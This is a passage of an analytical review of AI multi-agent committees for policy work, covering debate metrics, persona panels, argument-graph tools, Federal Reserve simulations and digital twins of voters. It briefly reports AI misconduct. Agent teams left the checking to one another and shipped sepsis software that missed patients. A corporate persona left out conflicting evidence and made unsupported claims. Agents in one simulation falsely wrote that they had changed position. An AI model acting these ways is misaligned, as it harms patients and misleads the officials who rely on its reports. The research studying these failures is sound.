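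These experiments can count mistakes because their questions have known answers. For a choice among health-insurance designs, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, propose to measure the discussion itself. In each round, every agent states its position on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A separate language model reads the debate so far and gives each message a score q, from 0 to 1, for how well it justifies that position. One of the measures is

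engagement = average of q × (size of the change in position)

taken over all agents and all rounds after the first. An agent that moves from −1 to 1 with a well-argued message (q = 0.8) contributes 1.6, while the same move with a poor justification (q = 0.1) contributes 0.2. Three other measures record whether agents move towards the others' earlier positions, whether one agent attracts most of the movement, and whether disagreement narrows gradually or collapses in a single round.

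People who compared pairs of debates on city planning and politics preferred the one with the better average on these measures 70% to 75% of the time. Whether a debate had reached consensus predicted their choice barely better than chance. The test is partly circular, though, because people were instructed to look for engagement, responsiveness and fair influence, which the measures record.

A sample of 100 questions with known answers provides a more independent check. When the first majority was wrong, debates that scored well on the measures recovered the right answer in 74% of cases, compared with 40% for debates that scored badly. Pitre and colleagues did not show that better discussion caused the recoveries, and easier questions may lead to both higher scores and more recoveries. A ministry could use the measures to detect when one persona dominated a discussion or when members gave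 up their objections all at once. But a good score doesn't show that the recommendation is right, because a committee that moved politely towards a shared mistake and gave fluent reasons would also score well.

### When everyone leaves the checking to someone else

Discussion exposes an error only if some member looks for it. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues found in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) that agents in teams often don't look. They tested five Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, comparing one agent working alone with a team of one manager and eight programmers running on the same model.

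In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams running on Mythos Preview than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. The teams' software saved money in return, but the researchers took the single agent's balance between the two goals as the standard.

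The transcripts suggested diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had found it. Across the five models, these differences accounted for 84% of the gap. They accounted for less of the gap on a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points.

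More communication between agents did not reliably solve the problem. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two most capable models, but having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable solution combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the whole system and could change any part of it.

Srinivasan and colleagues also tested something closer to a policy committee than programmers building separate modules. Eleven or twelve agents exchanged messages and drafted consulting proposals. With the older Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored clearly worse on ethics than a single agent's, but the gaps were smaller with the newer models. Like the programmers, a policy committee divides labour when it gives its members separate mandates. The economist may check costs and the patients' advocate may check access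 to care, while nobody checks whether the combined plan still fits under the spending cap.

### Where discussion has helped

The best evidence for discussion comes from groups of different models. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) studied groups of three drawn from small models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model first answered alone. The three then exchanged messages averaging about seven words for up to ten rounds and tried to agree.

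When the groups estimated how many disks were in a jar, their agreed figure had a squared error, on a logarithmic scale, about 16% lower than the average of the same three models' first estimates. Letting the models see one another's numbers without talking helped less. Groups also came closer than their members' average to human reviewers' verdicts on 100 research papers and to the results of the 2026 football World Cup. Their World Cup forecasts were about as accurate as a betting market's on 44 outcomes.

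Groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from discussion. This helps to reconcile the results, because Choi and colleagues, Hao and colleagues, and Kaesberg and colleagues all worked mainly with copies of one model. Copies have much the same information, so they have little to add to each other's answers. On this evidence, discussion is unlikely to help five personas on one model and more likely to help a committee with members from several developers.

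Even mixed groups were often less accurate than their best member. Google's model was more accurate than the groups on the jars and the football, and Anthropic's was more accurate on the research papers. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues argue that nobody could have known in advance which model would be best at each task. They leave open whether the gain holds for the largest models. One reason to doubt it is that in tests by Kaesberg and colleagues, discussion among copies of the larger Llama model beat a single copy reasoning step by step in only a few cases.

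Defenders of AI committees can also object that these multiple-choice tests are the wrong ones, because each question has one right answer, every member receives the same text, and nobody can propose a fifth option. Policy deliberation is supposed to combine scattered knowledge and improve the options, for example by proposing that a public insurance plan open in rural districts first. Prakash (2026) argues in *From Debate to Deliberation* that neither voting nor unstructured debate is deliberation, which he says has distinct phases, different roles for participants, rules for admitting new evidence, and an outcome someone can be held accountable for.

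The objection is fair and limits what the negative results can prove, but it is not evidence that discussion helps. In one policy simulation, messages between agents did not improve the predictions. Scattered knowledge is also a weaker argument for discussion in AI committees than in human ones. Human officials know things that their colleagues can learn only by asking them. An AI member's knowledge of a case comes from its training and its prompt, and an operator can put the same documents in every member's prompt before a vote. Discussion would also have to produce better results than that vote. It is most likely to do so when members search for their own evidence, when the documents are too long for one prompt, or when the members' training has taught them different things.

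## Committees that set out disagreement instead of settling it

The second argument for AI committees is that they can be useful even if they recommend nothing, because officials need to know which positions people could hold on a question, what each position is based on and whom each option affects. On this view, disagreement that remains at the end is a finding to report, and the weak results for voting and discussion matter less because nobody expects the committee to find a right answer.

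The argument still needs evidence that the committee includes the important positions and gives the real grounds for each, and that officials decide better with its account of the disagreement than without it.

### Two panels on one ventilator shortage

Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, describes ADEPT, a system in which AI personas debate problems in medical ethics. In the test case, an English health region expects 58 patients to need a ventilator within 72 hours and has only 32 machines. Its board must adopt one of four rules:

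- Option 1: give ventilators to the patients most likely to survive in the short term, reassess them every 48 hours, and allow a machine to go to someone else if a patient gets much worse.
- Option 2: rank patients by the same survival score. If some tie for the last ventilator, draw lots, with an extra ticket for people from the most deprived areas and front-line health staff.
- Option 3: allocate once by the first score, and never take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another.
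- Option 4: follow option 1, but add a point to the scores of essential workers.

Each persona's prompt contains a guiding principle, typical questions, criteria for deciding and a list of "forbidden moves". The consequentialist, for example, judges actions only by their results and may not rely on tradition or emotion as a final reason. The six members make opening statements, rebut one another and vote by secret ballot.

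Zohny ran the debate twice. Four members sat on both panels, and for the second run a deontologist, who reasons from universal duties, and a legal arbiter replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist.

| Member | Vote on first panel | Vote on second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Option 2 | Option 2 |
| Intensive-care nurse | Option 1 | Option 2 |
| Consequentialist | Option 1 | Option 2 |
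| Virtue ethicist | Option 2 | Option 3 |
| Catholic bioethicist | Option 2 | |
| Care ethicist | Option 2 | |
| Deontologist | | Option 3 |
| Legal arbiter | | Option 2 |

Both panels chose option 2 by four votes to two, but only the disability-rights advocate was in both majorities. According to the paper's abstract, the final positions of all four continuing members changed, but the published votes show only three changes.

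The majorities also had different reasons. On the first panel, the Catholic bioethicist objected to making one patient's death a means of saving another, and the care ethicist warned of recurring dread for families and staff. On the second, the legal arbiter argued that English law does not support withdrawing a ventilator solely to give it to someone else. The consequentialist had first estimated that option 1 would save six to nine more people, but it now switched to option 2 after also counting the harm from lawsuits, staff trauma and lost public trust.

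A board that saw only the two verdicts would conclude that option 2 is a safe choice. If it also read the transcripts, it could learn that a court ruling in favour of reallocation would remove one of the second majority's main arguments but barely affect the first majority's case. Mapping disagreement is meant to provide this kind of information.

Part of the apparent clash of values in the transcripts may be a disagreement about wording, which the board could have fixed with one sentence. The text of option 2 does not mention withdrawal. The nurse and the legal arbiter took it to rule out reallocation, while the virtue ethicist on the second panel held that only option 3 guaranteed this. Zohny also found that the care ethicist had cited two studies inaccurately, and that the consequentialist gave no data or method for its new costs.

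### What this shows about choosing the panel

Zohny concludes that the choice of perspectives can materially change the outcome even when the facts stay the same. The two debates are weak evidence for this. The recommendation did not change, and each panel debated only once, at a temperature of 0.7, so some of the changed votes may be due to chance.

Suppose that each continuing member votes for its usual option 80% of the time and for one particular alternative otherwise. If the same panel debated twice, a given member's two votes would differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The probability that at least three of the four members would change their votes is

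4 × 0.32³ × 0.68 + 0.32⁴ = 0.10

With these invented figures, about one pair of debates in ten would show this much change even if the members stayed the same. The calculation assumes that members vote independently. In a real debate their votes may shift together, which would make a large change by chance more likely.

Replacing two members at once also makes it hard to tell who influenced whom. In the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, his summary for general readers, Zohny attributes the nurse's switch to the legal arbiter, but the paper allows that the deontologist may have caused it. Eight personas can form 28 panels of six, and running each panel several times would show which members make a difference. A ministry could do this with software but hardly with human committees, which may be the best practical argument for a system like ADEPT.

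### KITA AI and the rules of its debate

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues designed KITA AI around needs that UN stakeholders had described to the United Nations University. Its three required modules run in sequence and add to a shared transcript.

The first module, the Agent Builder, turns a description of the policy problem into a set of personas. A language model proposes which demographic differences matter and gives each persona a value system, or the user specifies both. An optional module, the Contextualizer, can first search the web for background.

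The Debate Engine then puts each proposal into a standard form that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin described in 1958, with a claim, its evidence, and the reasoning that connects them. The members debate under the rules of a formal game. When they object to an argument, they must quote it, and the program treats an unanswered objection as conceded.

The program records the debate as a graph, with arguments as points and attacks as arrows between them. To find out whether the members have reached consensus, it applies the theory of argument graphs that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. The most cautious of Dung's rules works as follows:

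1. Accept an argument if nothing attacks it, or if every argument that attacks it has been rejected.
2. Reject an argument if an accepted argument attacks it.
3. Repeat until nothing changes, and leave the rest undecided.

In the health-financing case, the graph might contain three arguments:

- P, from the doctor: adopt option A, because a single public insurer can cover everybody within five years.
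- Q, from the economist, attacking P: option A would break the spending cap.
- R, from the rural official, attacking Q: the economist's estimate ignores the fixed budgets that would limit what clinics spend.

Nothing attacks R, so the program accepts it. It then rejects Q, which R attacks, and accepts P because no accepted argument attacks P. The outcome changes if R is missing or if the economist disputes R.

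| Attacks in the graph | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q attacks P | Rejected | Accepted | Absent |
| Q attacks P, R attacks Q | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted |
| Q attacks P, Q and R attack each other | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

In the last row, the program has no basis for choosing between the economist and the rural official. But it can report that the proposal depends on an unresolved dispute about clinic budgets, which a vote would have hidden. The commission then knows what to investigate.

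But a graph of this kind records only that one argument attacks another. A weak reply can defend a proposal as effectively as a strong one, and a member that overlooks an objection is treated as conceding it, so someone still has to judge the arguments themselves.

The third module, the Report Engine, assesses the proposals under a chosen value system, such as a philosophical tradition or the UN Sustainable Development Goals. It can assess the same transcript under several value systems, so an official can compare the results for each proposal. Another optional module, the Simulator, can connect the debate to outside models that estimate a policy's effects.

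KITA AI can also replay a past policy debate. Its backtesting pipeline limits web searches to dates before the debate ended and tries to reproduce the outcome. The underlying model may have learned that outcome in training, so another pipeline tests responsiveness by altering the starting facts and checking whether the proposals change. Reproducing the outcome would show some skill at prediction, but not that the system had found every important position.

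*KITA AI* treats lack of agreement as something to explain. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) uses it to decide what should happen next. The proposed system compares members' reasoning as well as their decisions and sorts cases into four states, each with a rule for whether to decide, inquire further or escalate the case. A ministry using such a system would treat a panel that agreed for conflicting reasons, as Zohny's first panel partly did, differently from one that agreed on both the decision and the reasons.

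### Contesting a single argument in OmouAI

An official who disagrees with a report from KITA AI can run the debate again with different personas. *OMOUAI* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) presents a program, OmouAI, that lets the official join the debate and challenge one argument at a time. The user enters a policy claim, selects goals to judge it by, and picks personas, which can be affected parties, experts or a devil's advocate that only attacks. When the user types an objection, the program restates it as a single argument and proposes where to attach it, and the user confirms or corrects the link.

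Every argument has a base score from 0 to 1. The score of a persona's factual argument depends on the evidence the persona finds for it, and the score of a persona's moral argument depends on how well it fits the persona's values. The score of a user's argument depends on how confident the user claims to be. The policy claim starts at a neutral 0.5, and a formula raises or lowers this score according to the arguments for and against the claim.

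Suppose that one argument with a score of 0.8 supports the claim and two with scores of 0.5 attack it. DF-QuAD, one of the formulas that OmouAI offers, combines the attackers into 1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75. Support exceeds attack by 0.05, so

claim = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525

The user now adds an objection with a score of 0.4. The combined attack rises to 1 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.85, and the claim falls to 0.475. Vasileiou and colleagues chose formulas under which such a change is guaranteed to move the result in the direction the user intends. An official can therefore trace exactly what an objection did, which is impossible when a model rewrites its answer. But the guarantee also covers bad objections, and an overconfident user has more influence than a cautious one.

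The result also depends on the formula. Another option in OmouAI, the quadratic energy model, adds up the attackers' scores instead of combining them as DF-QuAD does. Before the user's objection, support minus attack is then 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, and

claim = 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2² ÷ (1 + 0.2²) = 0.481

The same three arguments leave the claim slightly above neutral under one formula and slightly below it under the other. Users can switch formulas during a session, so they can at least check whether a verdict depends on the formula.

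### Positions that nobody represents

All three systems depend on who takes part. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues acknowledge that "a missing voice cannot be recovered downstream". If the health-financing committee has no rural official, argument R never enters the graph, and nothing in the report shows that it is missing. The Uehiro Oxford Institute gives the example of a panel that has no indigenous health advocate and so might never discuss certain injustices.

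A committee can leave out a perspective by accident. *Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) describes a simulated policy council that was supposed to cover six value perspectives. Two perspectives tied in one member's settings, and the order in which the program read the settings left creativity without a member of its own. Three of the seven members ended up focused on security.

Zohny's answer is to have the software suggest more personas when a debate neglects some kind of concern, and to have experts review the personas. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tested a similar idea with 19 students at an assembly on campus sustainability. Their tool transcribed the discussion and proposed three affected people who were absent, often including a local small-business owner or a member of the university's facilities staff. Some groups then added questions about small businesses to their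 list for an expert panel. Participants valued the new perspectives but found some of the output too general.

Such a tool can remind people of an obvious omission. It is less likely to identify a group that the underlying model also misses, since the model works only from its training and the transcript. One student feared that the tool would become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices".

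Humanitarian workers, conflict mediators and development experts raised the same objection more sharply when they tried two AI personas, a refugee in Chad and a fighter in Sudan. *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (Albrecht, 2025) reports that one participant asked why anyone would present refugees as AI creations when millions can tell their own stories. Albrecht recommends that the communities concerned have the right to approve, change or reject their personas. A health ministry's simplest safeguard would be to show the roster to patients' groups and district officials before the debate and ask who is missing.

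### Counting positions is not counting people

Zohny's panels each divided four to two, but this split does not measure how many doctors or patients would favour option 2, because the designer decides how many members hold each outlook. In Sela's council, the security perspective had three of seven votes only because of how the program assigned roles.

Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*, built a system for residents facing a proposed data centre, in which two AI personas, an environmental advocate and a corporate executive, argue over the same evidence. They warn that this format can make the two sides seem to carry equal weight when one has more power and the other bears more of the harm. Agreement between the personas can also mislead. One participant took it as a sign that a claim was credible, although both personas ran on the same model and drew on the same documents.

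The personas also affected which facts reached the reader. Without a persona, the system covered all 27 sub-questions. The corporate executive persona covered only 23, leaving out some evidence that conflicted with its priorities. It also produced 14 of the 20 unsupported claims in the persona tests, including one that data centres use recycled water for cooling. Coverage recovered to 26 or 27 when both personas took part, which is a point in favour of debate. Pačes-Wiles and colleagues recommend labelling personas clearly, adding more roles and keeping testimony from real residents visible.

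In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) propose separating two uses of AI agents, finding arguments and representing a population, which need different tests. Their agents gave varied reasons for both sides but did not reliably match public opinion. A report from an AI committee could therefore list the arguments without saying how many members took each side.

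A debate may be unnecessary even for finding arguments. In the same experiments, agents that saw only their own earlier messages scored at least as well as debating agents on justification, respect and concern for the common good. These scores measure the quality of the arguments, not how many different ones appear, so they do not show whether debate produces a wider range. A ministry should therefore compare the committee's list of arguments with one from agents working separately before paying for a debate.

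### Maps that depend on the machinery

Sela's results raise a deeper problem, because the option that won most often changed with the models even though the evaluators' assigned values stayed the same. In 120 simulated deliberations on child welfare and housing, three agents argued for three options, and seven evaluators with assigned values then ranked them independently. When every agent ran on the same small model, public housing won 23 of 25 housing runs. When the agents ran on different small models, rent control won 15 of 35 runs, public housing 12 and deregulation 3, with five ties.

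Sela measured agreement with an index that is 100% when all seven evaluators have the same first choice and about 14% when they are as divided as possible. Using a mix of models instead of copies of one model lowered the index from 70.9% to 46.1% on child welfare and from 46.0% to 22.9% on housing. Sela regards the agreement among copies as artificial and recommends mixed models for questions about values.

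A committee can disagree more without representing its assigned perspectives more faithfully. The three evaluators with the security perspective ran on different models and behaved quite differently on child welfare. One consistently supported established methods, while another often argued from performance instead. An official reading their reports might see a conflict of values, even though all three had been assigned the same values.

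To check for this, Sela had a stronger model score how well each evaluator's reasoning followed from its assigned values. For pairs of perspectives that ought to conflict, both sides reasoned faithfully in 55% of cases on child welfare and 45% on housing, including cases where they agreed. Giving more weight to higher-scoring evaluators changed the winning housing option in 19 of 35 runs. Sela's answer is to publish both the weighted and unweighted results and treat a gap between them as a warning. Larger models may keep to their assigned values better than the small ones in this experiment.

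How much disagreement a committee shows also depends on the form of the question. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, agents drafted rules for groups of AI agents in 1,000 open-ended discussions. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. Outcomes varied more when the agents had to divide a fixed budget instead. A commission might likewise find that its committee agrees when asked for "a fair health system" but disagrees widely when asked which services to cut.

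A map of disagreement can vary with the models, the scoring rule and the wording of the task, just as a recommendation can. One advantage of mapping is that a designer can combine the arguments from many runs into one list, whereas combining conflicting recommendations requires choosing among them. The combined list would show which arguments recur, but not which ones should persuade people.

### Evidence from officials

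There is little evidence that these maps help officials decide. Zohny's study involved no ethics committee, and the papers on KITA AI and OmouAI report no trials with users. The University of Birmingham's *Agents Who Argue* describes a July 2025 workshop where public-sector staff and researchers proposed uses for arguing agents, including mapping the stakeholders in a political system, but did not test whether the maps worked.

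Pačes-Wiles and colleagues ran the closest test of the benefit to readers. Their 15 participants were members of the public acting as residents before a town hall meeting. Each used a plain map with documents, a single chatbot and the system with two personas. Participants checked claims 21 times when using the personas, 12 times with the chatbot and 5 times with the plain map. But they discussed trade-offs slightly less often with the personas (8 times, compared with 11 for each of the others). The numbers are small, and the persona version had other new features, so the personas may not explain either difference.

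Li, Das and Shirado (2025), in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, worked with a university's emergency-preparedness team for about 16 months. Their agents simulated crowds at a graduation ceremony and did not debate policy, but the work influenced volunteer training and evacuation plans. The team came to trust the simulation after starting with scenarios it could check against reality. A health ministry could do the same with some claims in a committee's map, such as the distance to rural clinics, but it would have to ask patients whether they would accept longer waits in return for lower charges.

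## How well simulated members stand in for real people

If personas of patients answered as real patients do, a health ministry could put its questions to the personas and skip the survey. Fidelity is the degree to which simulated members match the views or votes of the people they stand for. The word can refer to three separate claims:

1. The committee predicts what a real body will decide.
2. It reproduces the real members' reasons.
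3. It represents the public, so that opinions are as common among its members as they are in the population.

A simulated commission can predict a real commission's decision without matching its members' votes and reasons or measuring public opinion. Suppose a real commission votes five to nothing for option B because option A would break the spending cap. A simulated commission votes three to two for option B on the grounds that rural clinics would do better. The simulation has predicted the decision, but it has two votes and the reason wrong, and it doesn't show how many residents want option B.

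### Simulating the US central bank

The Federal Open Market Committee sets the main US interest rate at eight scheduled meetings a year. It is a suitable case for testing the first claim because its decisions and votes are on record.

An early attempt, *MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024), replayed the Federal Reserve's eight rate-setting meetings of 2018. Five voting agents running on GPT-4o mini received the names, careers and personalities of real members, read economic briefings, debated and voted. The simulated committee made the same decision as the real one at six meetings. Always answering "hold" would have been right at four. But the real committee alternated between holding and raising the rate all year, so a rule of alternating the two would have been right at all eight.

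Individual votes matched less often than MiniFed's decisions, with 26 of the 40 simulated votes right, or 65%. The agents playing the chair and vice chair voted like their real counterparts 86% and 88% of the time, while those playing the other regular members ranged from 38% to 75%. The real members were unanimous at every meeting, so MiniFed could reach the right decision even with two of its five votes wrong. If five independent members are each right 65% of the time, Condorcet's formula gives their majority a 76% chance of being right, which is close to MiniFed's 75%.

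*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) simulated the Federal Reserve's 16 interest-rate meetings of 2023 and 2024, running each one five times. Its GPT-4o agents were an analyst who interpreted market prices, an economist who drafted three options, and three members who each represented a type of policymaker. The best version, which made the agents reason in very short drafts, predicted 15 of the 16 decisions (93.75%). On the other decision, it got the direction right but was off by a quarter of a percentage point. Always answering "hold" would have scored 56.25%. The two statistical models used for comparison got the direction right 62.5% and 31.25% of the time.

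Hou and colleagues do not report how often the outcome that futures markets favoured was right. That would be a more informative baseline, because the agents received the markets' probabilities for each outcome. All three versions of FedSight include discussion, so the results can't show whether discussion helped. With only 16 meetings, 15 successes are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 70% to almost 100%.

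Hou and colleagues also report a "stability" of 93.33%, the share of votes that matched the same member's most common vote across the five runs of a meeting. The inputs were identical in every run, so the figure does not show whether rewording them would have changed the votes. The researchers use it in place of a test of statistical significance, but rerunning the same 16 meetings adds no evidence about other meetings.

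*Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa, 2025) uses a harder test: 60 meetings between 2000 and 2025 at which the decision differed from the ones before and after it. Seven agents debated for up to ten rounds. Their personas ranged from strongly hawkish (keen to raise rates to control inflation) to strongly dovish (keen to cut them to help the economy). The agents had economic data and a report published two weeks before each meeting, but no market odds.

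| Simulation | Meetings | Right decisions | Right if always "hold" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniFed | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| FedSight AI, best version | 16 | 15 | 9 |
| Hawkish–dovish debate | 60 | 31 | 30 |

The last row slightly understates how well the debate did. Its F1 score, which here gives equal weight to raises, holds and cuts, was 0.476, compared with 0.415 for the same agents' vote before debating and 0.22 for always answering "hold". Still, the committee missed 11 of the 15 cuts. Debate also made the agents more likely to choose the safe answer, "hold", which rose from 234 to 296 of their 420 predictions, although the paper's conclusion states that debate lessened this bias.

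The agents followed their assigned personas only loosely. Before the debate, the strongly dovish agents predicted 15 rate increases and 13 cuts. This may be partly because Takano and colleagues had told the agents to predict the bank's decision rather than vote as their personas would.

### Whether the models already knew the outcomes

The models may have recalled these decisions from training instead of predicting them. Seok and colleagues checked for this by asking GPT-4o mini how car dealers around Cleveland had described demand in August and September 2018. It answered correctly, but after they told it to forget everything about the September meeting, most of its next answer conflicted with the record. An instruction cannot erase what a model learned in training, though, and the model may have followed this one by giving wrong answers. Their sample prompt for the chair's persona at the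 May 2018 meeting also contains the viewpoint "Keep interest rates unchanged", which matches the real chair's vote.

The hawkish–dovish prompts state the month of the meeting. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* gives GPT-4o mini's knowledge cutoff as October 2023, so the model could have known most of the outcomes. The weak results suggest that it made little use of that knowledge. FedSight's agents ran on the larger GPT-4o. If the same cutoff applies, six of FedSight's 16 meetings, including all four rate rises, took place early enough to be in the training data. Hou and colleagues reply that their agents reason from documents of the time and outperform models that rely on memory alone, but an agent with documents can still remember the outcome.

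A model's stated training cutoff does not reliably rule out knowledge of later events. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, a version of GPT-3.5 with a stated cutoff of September 2021 used the right outcome-specific term in its answers to four of six questions about events from 2023 onwards. The safest test is to record a simulated committee's predictions before the real body meets.

None of the three central-bank projects properly tests whether the agents reproduced the members' reasons. FedSight compares the simulated committee's final statement with the real one and finds a similarity of about 74%. The version that predicted the most decisions scored slightly lower on this measure than the basic version. Central banks also reuse much of their wording from one statement to the next, so two statements can be similar even if the reasons behind them differ. A better test would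 compare the agents' arguments with the real committee's transcripts, which the committee releases after five years.

### Predicting the fate and effects of AI policies

*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (September 2026) covers a wider range of decisions, drawing on 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses. One test asked whether 99 bills had passed. Of these, 38 had passed and 61 had failed. The researchers scored the predictions by

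balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of passed bills predicted to pass + share of failed bills predicted to fail)

so that always predicting failure would score only 0.50.

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rule using only whether the bill is US federal | 0.86 |
| Model with the bill's text | 0.80 |
| Model with the text and earlier events | 0.89 |
| Eight agents, three rounds and a final synthesis | 0.96 |

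The simple rule works because the US Congress passes very few AI bills. Of the 558 the researchers counted since 2015, 14 became law. A model that had the bill's text did worse than this rule. The committee scored 0.96, but 64% of the bills had been decided before its models finished training, and the records of which models and bills were used in the test are incomplete. The researchers therefore do not treat the passage scores as a controlled forecasting test.

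A second test scored predictions of which groups a policy would help or harm. A separate language model had extracted the reference answers from published expert analyses. A single prompt that covered every affected group did better than separate agents that each played one group. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and give equal weight to benefits and harms. Always giving the more common answer would score 0.39.

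| Model | One prompt for all groups | Separate agents | Agents after reading the others' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

The researchers suggest that a model judges better when it can compare all the groups at once. More detailed personas did not reliably help. Describing what each group does, wants and fears lowered DeepSeek-V3's score for separate agents from 0.61 to 0.45, though it helped GPT-3.5. Sixteen worked examples from earlier policies raised scores in eight of nine settings. A ministry that wants to know whom a reform affects may therefore do better with one prompt and examples from past policies than with separate agents given detailed personas.

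On 20 policies, twenty rounds of messages between agents didn't improve Qwen2.5-72B's score. By the tenth round, it had fallen by 0.09 when agents chose whom to message and by 0.04 when every agent read all the others' answers. Neither score recovered by round 20. In a third format, agents read only opposing answers and either rebutted them or conceded. The score stayed at 0.73, mainly because agents had changed just 4% of their answers by the end. On 151 policies, 20 rounds of messages raised DeepSeek-V3's score by 0.015 and lowered Qwen's by 0.01.

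The researchers also simulated arguments over the 2022 US controls on semiconductor exports, with agents playing governments, chipmakers and others. In three discussions of ten rounds each, no agent changed its recorded stance, but agents wrote 14 times that they had changed position. In 12 of those cases, the agent had only restated that it wanted to expand the controls. An official who read only the transcript could have wrongly concluded that the agents were negotiating.

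Another experiment tested whether agents respond to each other's arguments. Researchers took 121 cases in which an agent had accepted another's proposal for joint action, and restarted the agent from the same point with different prompts. The agent adopted the action in 5.8% of cases when the prompt contained no proposal, 35.5% when it contained the other agent's full argument, and 40.5% when it only named the action as an option. The difference between the last two figures is within the margin of error, so the arguments had no detectable effect beyond that of mentioning the option.

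Agents can also identify the right parties but misunderstand how they are connected. In a simulation of a US programme that provides computing power to researchers, agents playing NVIDIA and Microsoft each proposed a partnership with the other. In reality, the two companies contributed separately to a programme run by the federal government.

Many simulations are never checked this way. The same paper cites a review by Larooij and Törnberg, who found that 15 of 35 studies of such agents relied only on whether the behaviour seemed plausible.

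### Matching individual people

Testing the third claim, that personas represent the public, requires comparing their answers with those of real people. Argyle and colleagues found earlier that GPT-3, when given personal backstories, could imitate the spread of survey answers in many groups. More recent results are mixed, and Jang and colleagues' agents did not reliably match public opinion.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* tests digital twins, which are models set up to answer as a particular person or organisation would. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers chose between pairs of policy proposals. The study trained six models on the choices of half the volunteers, then used them to predict the other half's choices from each person's age, sex, education, location and political leaning. The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, was right 76.68% of the time and the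 next best about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models usually did better than assuming that everyone prefers the proposals of the candidate on their own side. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives, and for people with a college education than for those without. Santurkar and colleagues found a different pattern in 2023, with the closest match for young, low-income moderates who had not finished high school. A ministry therefore can't apply one standard correction to every model. Some twins also changed their choice in more than 30% of cases when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order.

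The twins were more useful for estimating the group's overall priorities. The choices of a random 5% of the volunteers explained about 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were with all 267. Adding predicted choices for some of the other volunteers raised this to about 75%, and giving the models some of each person's own earlier choices improved the estimates further. But changing which personal details the models received made little difference, which suggests that they had mostly learned which proposals were popular with everyone. The experiment estimated the priorities of the volunteers, not of the Brazilian public, so it does not show that twins can correct for an unrepresentative sample.

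### How accurate personas can flatten a group

Personas can predict individuals fairly well and still misrepresent their group. The Brazilian twins ran at temperature zero, so two people with the same personal details got the same prediction for any pair of proposals, even if they actually disagreed.

Suppose that 70% of rural residents prefer option B and 30% prefer option A, and that every rural persona chooses B. The personas' answers match those of individual residents 70% of the time. But a panel of 100 of these personas would show unanimous support for B, leaving out the view held by 30% of residents.

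Sampling could restore the variation. If each persona answered "option B" with a probability of 0.7, the panel would show roughly the right split. Its accuracy for individuals would then fall to

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

because a persona would often give the minority answer for someone in the majority. Designers who select personas for individual accuracy will therefore tend to choose ones that exaggerate agreement within groups. Raising the temperature is not enough to fix this, because the spread of answers then depends on the model's own probabilities, which may not match the residents' opinions. A ministry would have to compare the whole distribution of answers with a survey, group by group.

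Discussion can further reduce the differences between simulated members, as it did when the hawkish and dovish agents converged on "hold". For a committee meant to reveal disagreement, this is more serious than a few wrong predictions, because minority views within each group are the most likely to disappear.

### Twins of political parties

The Swiss part of *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* builds each agent from a much richer record, one lawmaker's votes, speeches and related documents from 2003 to 2023. A mediator model then drafts statements for the party on laws that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026.

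To check the agents, the study scored how well party press releases represented each lawmaker, once using the agent's older records and once using the lawmaker's later speeches on the same law. The correlation between the two scores was 0.68 for the Social Democrats, 0.54 for the Greens, 0.43 for the Liberals, 0.25 for the Centre and 0.22 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party. Agents modelled on conservatives matched the real lawmakers less closely in both the Swiss and the Brazilian data, perhaps because conservative lawmakers hold more varied views or because left-wing lawmakers state their demands more explicitly in speeches. Gaps in the models' training data could also contribute. A committee of such agents could tilt to the left even if its designer gave every party a fair share of seats.

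The mediator's statements usually covered more of a party's internal factions than the party's press release did. They covered more on 10 of 12 laws for the Social Democrats and 9 of 10 for the Centre, but on only 3 of 7 for the small Evangelical People's Party. However, the agents did the scoring themselves, and no lawmaker judged whether the statements were fair. Press releases also serve a different purpose, since parties often want to appear united.

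### The Habermas Machine and its real participants

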